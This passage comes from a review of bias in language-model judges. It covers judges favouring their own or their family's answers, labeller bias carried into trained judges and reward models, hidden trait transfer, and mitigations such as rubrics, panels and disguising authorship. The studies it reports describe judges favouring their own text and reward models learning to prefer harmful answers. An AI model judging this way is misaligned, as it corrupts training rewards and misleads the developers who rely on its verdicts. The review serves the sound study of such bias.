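LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own both times in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its β was −0.229. In total, eight models had a positive β, nine had a negative one, and three had one close to zero.

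Some of these models were too weak as judges for their results to mean much. In a test where one answer in each pair was clearly better, seven of the 20 chose it less than 80% of the time. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

Yang and colleagues' formula does not remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although they argue that subtracting the baseline does so. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers from both sides, so it is 50% for a judge that always picks the longer answer, whatever that judge writes itself. If the judge also writes the longest answers, it will almost always choose its own and have a β near 0.5, even though it would reward any model's long answer equally. A general preference for length or style could partly explain LongCat's high score.

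### The same answer, judged by its author and by others

Another method keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, to answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven.

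On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The advantage was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Every judge ranks the same text, so the answer's quality cancels out and the measure reflects only disagreement with other judges, which isn't always error. A model that treats one drug as safer than another will recommend it when answering and probably favor that recommendation when judging. If the other seven models are wrong about the drug, the measure counts a correct verdict as bias. This may help explain why all eight judges appear biased while the results from equal-quality pairs are mixed. The two studies also used different models and tasks, however.

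### Family preference

Measuring a judge's preference for related models raises similar problems. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, on 194 prompts. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own text, which rules out self-preference.

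An obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, counting a split verdict as half a win, and gave the other families an average of 46.0%, which suggests a bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, slightly less than its average for the others, which suggests no bias.

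But Qwen's answers were stronger than Yi's. The other families' judges gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi only 42.1%. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other families' judges did. By the same measure, Gemma's judge favored its own family by 8.4 points and Llama's by 3.4, and the average across the four families was 6.7.

Unmeasured differences in quality could still explain some of the family effect, but a comparison with human judgements makes that less likely. Two annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, for 248 of the pairs that all four judges had evaluated. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged. This is only a rough check, because the annotators often disagreed.

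The 6.7-point effect may be an underestimate. Judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers scored those pairs as ties. This removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs. The effect was 21.1 points in the remaining pairs, but these were not a random sample, and judges that reversed less often contributed more of them.

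*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a similar difference between model families on HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which judges check answers against written criteria. Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and the 4B model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

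Family preference could also distort measurements of self-preference. In the medical study, the seven other judges included a second model from the author's developer. If that model also favoured the author's answer, the figure of 1.22 positions would understate the author's bias.

### Recognition, familiarity and style

Self-recognition, the explanation that Panickssery and colleagues tested, predicts that bias depends on whether the judge takes the text to be its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task in which models write nothing, so writing style could not differ. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, styles, characters and settings. They repeated this 30 times, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale.

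The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the judges showed no consistent self-preference when they didn't know which model had made each selection. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average, and Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

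The researchers then controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges whose ratings barely varied. The average self-preference of the remaining eight was 0.003 points. With all ten included, it was 0.181, but this was no longer significant in a statistical model that let the effect differ between judges. The effect differed widely between judges in that model, so an average near zero may hide biases in opposite directions.

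In a second experiment, the judges saw a label attributing each selection either to themselves ("your own selection") or to "another language model". They rated selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their ratings without labels, six of the ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own and lower ratings to those labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals rewritten in a uniform style, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility rating.

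Believing that an answer is its own can therefore bias a judge. But judges usually don't see labels saying who wrote an answer, so this bias explains ordinary self-preference only if they recognize their own text unaided. In the medical study, however, showing judges the name of the model behind each answer reduced self-preference by 0.094 positions. A model's name may have less effect than an explicit "your own" label, because a judge may not know its exact name and may be influenced by the reputations of the rival models it sees named.

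A judge model may prefer its own text because the text is familiar, even if it doesn't recognize the text as its own. A language model's output tends to be text to which it assigns high probability, and therefore low perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri compared models' verdicts with people's and found that the models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it.

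Predictability could also account for family preference. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant.

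The drop does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because shared training could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and closer to what that judge considers good. The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. They point out that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

If familiarity is one cause of self-preference, using a judge built from a user model would not remove the problem completely. UserLM-8b would not have written any of the answers it compared, but it might still favour text that is familiar to Llama, because it was trained from Llama's weights. This is a prediction, because the studies of family preference tested only assistant models.

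Shared style overlaps with familiarity, since a model can easily predict its own phrasing and layout. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two base Llama models in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the 70B model and from 18.7 to 7.2 for the 8B model. Style therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect, but the rewriting would also have made the answers harder to recognize and changed their probabilities. In the DBG study, training two models on the same data also reduced their self-preference, but that result too has more than one possible explanation.

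Current evidence does not identify a single cause of self-preference. Authorship labels can change ratings of identical content, and the likelihood results suggest that judges can favour familiar text even without a label. A judge could have both biases, so hiding the labels would not remove any bias towards familiar text.

### Self-preference in résumé screening

Self-preference could have direct consequences in hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to screen applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had each judge model compare résumés written by people with versions written by itself or by other models. The judges consistently preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

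The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. If 20% of the self-written résumés were shortlisted, for example, about 25% to 32% of those written with the employer's model would be. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

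Comparing a model's résumés with human-written ones cannot separate self-preference from a general preference for the polish of machine-written text. Comparisons with other models' résumés are more informative, and the judges generally favoured their own versions there too. Simple measures aimed at self-recognition cut the bias by more than half, which suggests that recognition contributed to it. However, an applicant who wrote their own résumé is at the same disadvantage whether the screening model recognized its own text or preferred familiar phrasing.

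## Whether a labelling model's biases pass to the judge trained on its labels

If an assistant model favours its own text, a judge trained on its labels, as JudgeLM was on GPT-4's, may come to favour that text too. The mathematics of preference training gives good reason to expect this, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with it. However, few of the experiments trained a judge, and a literature search found none that varied only the source of the labels.

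### Why training should copy the bias

Suppose an assistant model labels pairs in which exactly one answer is in its own style. Let δ be the quality of that answer minus the quality of the other, and let b be a bonus that the labeller gives to its own style. Then

log-odds that the labeller picks the own-style answer = δ + b

P(own-style answer wins the label) = σ(δ + b)

Chen and colleagues derived the DBG score by using the same formula to describe the judge under test, whereas here it describes the model that writes the training labels. With b = 0.4, an own-style answer of equal quality wins σ(0.4) = 59.9% of the labels instead of 50%. If the own-style answer is slightly worse, with δ = −0.2, it wins 55% of the labels, but would win 45% without the bias.

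The Bradley-Terry loss fits score gaps to the log-odds in the labels, so the new judge learns δ + b as the difference in quality and scores answers in the labeller's style 0.4 too high. If a developer uses this judge as a reward with β set to 1, training multiplies the odds of an answer in the labeller's style by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

More labels from the same model make the judge learn the bias more precisely, without reducing it. With 100 labels on equally good pairs, the own-style share would typically land within about five percentage points of 59.9%, and with 10,000 labels within half a point. Labels from an unbiased source reduce the bias. If they make up half of the data, the own-style answer wins 54.9% of the labels and the learned bonus falls to about 0.2.

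The model's assumptions are that the bonus is the same for every question, that the judge has no preferences of its own before training, and that the two answers differ in style. The last is needed because the bonus cancels out if both answers are in the labeller's style.

Most importantly, the judge must be able to detect the style. If it can't, and the style appears equally often on the better and the worse answer, the bonus for that style adds little more than noise to the labels. For example, if the better answer leads by one point, it wins 80.2% of the labels when it has the style and 64.6% when its rival does. The average is 72.4%, so the judge learns a gap of 0.96 points instead of 1.

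The style is probably not hard to detect. In their study of preference leakage, Li and colleagues trained three versions of a student model, each on text from a different assistant. A small classifier identified which version had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The assistants did roughly as well as guessing when asked to recognize their own students' answers, so a style can be easy to learn from examples even when a prompted model can't identify it.

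### How large the bonus might be

A bonus of 0.4 is realistic for at least one widely used model. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers, relative to human labels, by 10.0 percentage points more than six control judges did (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.5). When answers are equally good, an excess of 10 points corresponds to a bonus *b* of about 0.4. GPT-5, from the same developer, favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers by 5.3 points.

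The bonus that a labelling model gives its own family can be much smaller. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits of AI models, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 annotate the same comparisons for traits. Replacing the Gemini annotator with the Claude one lowered the trait strengths of Gemini models by 0.025 and raised those of Claude models by 0.016, relative to GPT models. Both shifts are consistent with family preference, but they concern how strongly an answer shows a trait, not which answer is better.

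The labeller may also give this bonus to text written by other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, and did not detect any extra preference for their own. If a labeller gives the same bonus to all assistant-written text, the bonus cancels out when assistants wrote both answers, as they usually do in preference data. The judge could still learn to favour assistants over human writers from pairs with one answer from each, and replacing one assistant labeller with another would not prevent this.

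### Judges trained on labels from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo

The experiment closest to a direct test is in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned the same assistant model, Mistral 7B Instruct, on verdicts from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both labellers judged the same questions and answer pairs, taken from two existing datasets, AutoJ-pairwise and Preference Collection. The new judges learned to produce both the label and the written reasons in each verdict.

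To test for bias towards GPT-4, the researchers used some of the answer pairs in the OffsetBias benchmark. In each pair, another model wrote the better answer, and GPT-4 wrote the worse one under instructions to go off topic, make factual errors or leave the answer incomplete. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo as labeller | GPT-4 as labeller | Gap |
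|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise, all items | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 points |
| AutoJ-pairwise, items with identical labels | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 points |
| Preference Collection, all items | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 points |
| Preference Collection, items with identical labels | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 points |

The judges trained on GPT-4's labels did worse on this test in every case, but they did better on two general benchmarks of human preferences, by 0.5 to 5.3 points when trained on all items. If GPT-4 were simply the better labeller, its judges should have done better on both kinds of test, so a bias passed on in training is a plausible explanation.

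However, the judges may have picked up the bias from the labellers' written reasons rather than their labels. When Liu and colleagues kept only the items on which both labellers had chosen the same answer, the judges' training data differed only in the reasons. The gap shrank on AutoJ-pairwise but grew slightly on Preference Collection. Liu and colleagues conclude that labels and reasons both contribute, but only the AutoJ-pairwise result supports a separate role for labels. The reasons could plausibly teach a bias by themselves. GPT-4's feedback often praised depth, citations and informativeness, which are common features of its own answers, and a judge trained on that feedback praised vividness and depth in off-topic answers. A reward model trained only on labels would have no such reasons in its training data.

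All four pairs of judges also did much worse than guessing. Even the judges trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels chose GPT-4's bad answer about 70% of the time or more, so most of their preference for these answers must have another source. It could be the starting weights, the style of the answers, or a bias that the two labellers share, since OpenAI made both. Because GPT-4 wrote every bad answer in the test, a judge that prefers GPT-4's text would get the same result as one that prefers any polished but wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues' replacement method, which substitutes another model's equally bad answers, could distinguish these two cases.

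### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues studied how a judge evaluates a model trained on the output of a model related to the judge. They call the resulting bias preference leakage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The original three models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

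Their score compares two judges, each with its own student. For each student,

excess = (W_related − W_mean) / W_mean

where W_related is the win rate from the judge that taught the student, and W_mean is the average of the win rates from both judges. The preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the mean is 50% and the score is 20%.

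With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score averaged 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was near zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. The large scores all involve Gemini, which suggests that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. A labeller's bonus may apply to a style that several developers' models share.

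The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the writer of the training text and the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
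| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Inheritance had nearly as strong an effect as using the same model, so a judge's preferred style can persist after being copied twice. The effect was much weaker between models in the same family. The judges from a different series were also older and probably less consistent, which may partly explain their low score.

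Style seems to explain much of the leakage. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when it removed their formatting. The score rose with the share of training text that came from the related model, and the researchers found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

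All of this is only indirect evidence about judges trained on a model's labels. The experiment changed the model under evaluation, not the judge. It therefore supports the premise that assistant models favour text in a related style, but it doesn't show that a new judge learns this bias from labels. The score also includes no independent measure of quality, so it shows only that the two judges disagree in ways that favour their own students.

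One part of the study comes closer to testing this. The researchers first trained Mistral on human-written data, then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose the better of two responses to each prompt. They trained one student on each model's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely without a separate reward model. The two students' training differed only in these choices, and the score was 5.2%. Each labeller's choices had evidently shifted the student's writing somewhat towards what that labeller prefers.

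Christian and colleagues explain that the change in an answer's log-probability during DPO training can serve as a reward score, so a student trained with DPO contains an implicit judge fitted to the labels. Li and colleagues tested only what the student wrote, not which answers this implicit judge would prefer.

An explicit reward model might pick up more of the bias than the student's writing reveals. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was harmful, all from medicine or all from finance, and tested them on 799 pairs from eight areas of advice. The reward models preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of pairs after medical training and 95.5% after financial training. Models trained on the same pairs with DPO assigned the harmful answer a higher likelihood in 66.8% and 71.2% of pairs. The two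 measures are not fully comparable, and these labels were far more extreme than any normal style bonus. Still, a small set of skewed labels can change a judge's preferences well beyond the subject it was trained on.

### The effect of shared training data

In the DBG study, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same collection of instructional conversations, UltraChat-200k, with the same settings. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's. After training, the DBG scores were 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen.

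The comparison figures are unclear. The paper gives scores of 10.5 and 2.1 points for the Instruct versions of the two models, but a few lines later gives 6.1 and 7.6 for models with the same names. The first pair probably belongs to the base models, since the paper presents them as the scores before fine-tuning. Both scores fell whichever pair is used as the baseline, but Qwen's fell by only one point if its baseline is 2.1.

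This experiment shows that training data can change a judge's self-preference, but UltraChat contains conversations, not preference labels. The training also changed the answers being judged. If both models learned to write in the same style, the bonus would cancel out even if neither judge had become less biased. A stricter test would have the retrained judges compare the original answers.

### Traits that pass without a visible style

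The bonus model assumes a style that the new judge can detect, but some traits pass through training signals that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that it loved a certain animal. They then used its internal probabilities to pick the better and worse of several number sequences written by another copy. Training the second copy on these choices with DPO made it more likely to name the same animal as its favourite. The effect was clear for cats and lions but barely present for pandas. Results were weaker and inconsistent when the judge gave its verdicts as text, as judges normally do.

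Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with a judge's scores in place of labels. The student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and its preference shifted towards the judge's preferred animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

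Both studies trained assistants, so they too don't show whether a judge would acquire such traits. But they suggest that rewriting training answers in a uniform style might not remove every bias if the labeller and the new judge started from the same weights. They also suggest that the effect of labels depends on the student's starting weights, because the same judge's scores can affect one student and not another.

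### Labels against starting weights

Liu and colleagues varied the labeller and kept the starting weights fixed, as did Li and colleagues in the DPO part of their study. Both studies can therefore show an effect of labels, although the labels in Liu and colleagues' study came with written reasons. Christian and colleagues varied the starting weights and kept the labeller fixed, so the differences they found between Llama and Gemma judges must come from those weights.

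Christian and colleagues also tried two non-overlapping sets of preference data, and the choice of set made little difference to the gap between the Llama and Gemma judges. They found a striking gap even between two published reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. The training method for those models was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, and it may also have preserved its biases.

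*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) puts more weight on the training data. It tested whether prefixes that mention a race or gender affect a model's preferences. The models had different patterns of bias before preference training but similar ones afterwards, consistently favouring "black" among the racial prefixes and "woman" among the gender prefixes. Because every model had learned from the same preferences, the shared pattern probably came from the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models it tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, and it links such preferences to skews in the training data of widely used reward models. That link is a correlation, and the skews can reflect which answers were offered for labelling as well as the labeller's taste.

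These results are compatible. Christian and colleagues also saw their judges move closer together early in training, and some preferences may be easier to overwrite than others. The bonus model predicts the same general pattern. Suppose a judge inherits a preference of 0.8 for some style and then trains on labels with a bonus of 0.4. As the number of labels grows, its preference should move from 0.8 towards 0.4 rather than zero, because more data weakens the inherited preference but reinforces the labeller's bias.

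A direct test would vary the labelling assistant and the judge's base model separately. Researchers could have two unrelated assistants label the same pairs without giving reasons, then train judges from two different base models on each set of labels. They could measure the effect of the labels by comparing judges that started from the same base model, and the effect of the base model by comparing judges trained on the same labels. Human labels on the same pairs would provide a reference for quality and help to reveal any bias the two assistants share, which comparing them only with each other would miss.

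Naous and colleagues propose building a judge from UserLM-8b. If GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, each additional batch would move the judge's preferences closer to GPT-4's. With enough labels, those preferences would probably depend more on the labeller than on the starting model.

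## The case for keeping assistant-written labels and correcting them

If a judge's preferences come to match its labels, a developer worried about assistant bias can either find a different labeller or keep the assistant and correct its bias. The assistant is worth keeping because its labels are cheap and fairly consistent, it can draw on knowledge that users lack, and the developer can give it written instructions not to reward flattery. The corrections that researchers have tested usually reduce self-preference without removing it, and their effect on sycophancy is mostly unknown.

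### What assistant labels offer

In their study of equally good answers, Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, or about two cents per score. They estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three annotators per answer, each taking two to three minutes per score and earning $25 an hour. At those prices, a developer could use a panel of models and still save most of the money. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Lambert says that synthetic data let people who could not afford human data work in the field, though it worked only once models as good as GPT-4 arrived.

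Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that human data was at first the only reliable source of feedback. The Manning edition gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. More labels reduce noise but not bias, which seems to favour human data, but a steady bias is easier to correct. If a labeller always adds 0.4 to answers in its own style, a developer can subtract 0.4 from the trained judge's scores for those answers, but only after finding and measuring the bias.

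But assistant labels are not always consistent. Yang and colleagues' two models scored 91.4% of answers within one point of each other on a ten-point scale, but the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.66. In Awuni and colleagues' study of family preference, the judges reversed more than half of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

An assistant's knowledge helps most with answers that users can't check, such as the reply about the antihistamine, but it doesn't help when the assistant is wrong too.

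The written standard is the advantage most relevant to sycophancy. It comes from Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles, had a model choose the better of two answers according to one of them, and trained a reward model on these choices. The model labelled answers only for harmlessness, while people still labelled them for helpfulness. Flattery usually looks helpful rather than harmful, so much of the job of penalizing it still fell to human raters.

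Later standards cover general quality as well. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told their judges to take the user's point of view, but also to check the facts first, give priority to any errors and ignore length. A developer could add a rule that agreement with the user is not a merit, and that an answer correcting a false belief is better than one that doesn't. For the student's essay about using ten per cent of the brain, that rule would favour the correction even though the student asked only for praise. A simulated user that followed the same rule would no longer react as the student would.

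### Making labels from deliberately worse answers

A judge can also learn from pairs in which the developer already knows which answer should win. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, created such pairs without any human preference labels. Their method had four steps:

1. Mixtral, an open assistant model, answered a question from WildChat. The researchers used 20,582 questions that called for reasoning.
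2. Mixtral altered the question slightly and wrote a good answer to the altered version. If the original asked how to boil an egg, for example, the altered question might ask how to poach one. The second answer should be worse for the original question, so it became the intended loser.
3. The current judge compared the two answers 15 times and wrote out its reasoning each time. The researchers kept one judgement that chose the intended winner and discarded the pair if there was none.
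4. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on the judgements they had kept, then used the result as the judge in the next round. Each round of training started again from the original Llama weights.

Mixtral provided the judgements for the first round, and Llama did so for the rest. After five rounds, Llama's score on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same model trained in a similar way on human-labelled data scored 85.6, although a conventional reward model trained on that data reached 88.8. The method evidently taught Llama to solve RewardBench's harder comparisons, but its agreement with human verdicts on MT-bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

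Mixtral wrote both answers in each pair, so a preference for Mixtral's style would largely cancel out. The intended winner also did not depend on any model's preferences, although the written reasons did. But these pairs mainly teach a judge to detect answers that miss the question. They would not teach it to choose between the candid and flattering answers to the student, since both address the request. To adapt the method, a model could write one candid answer and one flattering answer, with the flattering one labeled the loser.

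Llama 3 is old, and the benchmark gain is mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since trained judges to reason at length before giving a verdict. Some use reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts, while others train judges to copy a stronger model's reasoning or still use self-improvement. These judges did better on benchmarks, but a benchmark score does not show what happens when a judge supplies the reward for training another model.

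### Disguising the judge's own answers

If judges favour answers they recognize as their own, disguising those answers should reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. They concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. In these cases, judges were more likely to choose their own answer if they recognized it as theirs (correlation 0.63).

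Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table gives results for four of the nine judges tested. The last column also includes cases where the judge's own answer was the correct one.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong, before | After synonym replacement | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
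| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 points |

The gains were modest, and three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with DeepSeek-V3 falling the most, by 2.8 points. The synonyms did not seem to make the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality, and the changes affected judges more when the altered answer was their own than when they compared two other models' answers.

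To remove the differences in style more completely, the researchers then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-recognition rose, and judges chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the answers don't differ in style, a judge picks the one it agrees with. They think self-preference can't be eliminated completely, because that would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

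Some of the preference that returned may therefore be repeated error rather than favouritism, and rewording will not correct that. The paraphrase could also have weakened the rival's answer. But in a further test, the three strongest of the five main judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written themselves, so style still affected their choices.

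Mahbub and Feng altered only one answer in each pair. A developer preparing training labels might prefer to alter both, since altering only one could introduce a new difference between the answers, but Mahbub and Feng did not test this.

### Breaking the verdict into parts

Yang and colleagues changed the judge's instructions instead of the answers. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won at least three of these five comparisons won overall. The idea is that familiar formatting may improve a judge's general impression of an answer but is less likely to make it win all five comparisons.

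This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had strongly favoured their own answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The judges could still recognize clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before an ordinary verdict did not have the same effect and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

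A rubric takes the same idea further by giving the judge a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested judges on rubrics whose criteria a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. It measured how often judges wrongly marked failed criteria as passed. It then divided each judge's error rate for its own answers by its error rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

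For criteria about following instructions, the ratios ranged from about 1 to 1.5, and most were not statistically distinguishable from 1. They were much higher for some models judging code, at 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged about 97% of all the code tests correctly, so its mistakes were rare, but they were much more common when it judged its own failures. Here too, some of the difference may come from repeated error rather than favouritism.

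Judges were also too lenient with other models from their own family. In some cases, they were over 50% more likely to pass an answer on a criterion it had failed when the answer came from themselves or another model in the family. Rubrics still produced much less self-preference than direct comparisons of two answers, but no less than asking for a single score. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers with or without a rubric.

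On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, judges showed stronger self-preference on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. A rule against flattery would often be a communication criterion, so it might be among the harder ones for a judge to apply fairly.

### Panels of judges

A developer can also divide the labelling between several model families. Suppose models from families A, B and C each label a third of the pairs, and each gives a bonus of 0.4 to its own family's style. When an answer from A is compared with an equally good answer from B, A's model chooses A's answer 59.9% of the time, B's model chooses it 40.1% of the time and C's model 50%. The average is 50%, so the bonuses cancel out.

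The panel models' self-preferences do not cancel out when A is compared with D, a family outside the panel. If the two answers are equally good, A's model chooses A's answer 59.9% of the time and the other two models choose it 50% of the time, for an average of 53.3%. A judge trained on these labels would learn a bonus of about 0.13 for A over D, a third of the original. With ten families on the panel, the average would fall to 51.0%. Adding D's model to the panel would remove the disadvantage for D, but not for other outside families.

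If the three models all voted on every pair instead of dividing the pairs between them, and their votes were independent, A would get 54.9% of the labels against D. Voting also magnifies small differences in quality by about as much as it magnifies the bias, so the bias doesn't grow relative to quality.

These figures assume that each family prefers a different style. If A and B shared a style, and both their models gave it the bonus, A would win 56.6% of the labels against D and 53.3% against C, even though C is also on the panel. The preference leakage study gives some reason to expect such overlap, because GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias relative to each other. A panel of models from three developers may therefore provide fewer than three independent judgments.

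In the rubric study, the majority verdict of a panel of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as the individual judges' verdicts and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and the diversity of families mattered less.

UDA, the method developed by Zhang and colleagues, trains judges' ratings to move towards the consensus of a panel. It starts with Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. After each comparison, the rating of an answer's author changes according to

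new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the ordinary Elo system, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far ratings can move. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K separately for each comparison and to replace the result with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can give less weight to a win that may reflect self-preference. It is trained without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

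On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average that the other judges gave them. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

The plain average of the ten judges' original ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who can run the whole panel may not need the network. The network is more useful for correcting a single judge. A second version of UDA, without information about the judge's own answer, made judges agree with one another slightly more but reduced their correlation with people to 0.51, so agreement between judges is not enough to show that their bias has fallen.

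### When the trained judge supplies the reward

A judge can agree closely with its labeller and still be a poor source of reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The training data was about 164,000 examples that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had scored from 0 to 9. The experiment treated those scores as correct.

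Some judges learned to give only a score. Others first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81

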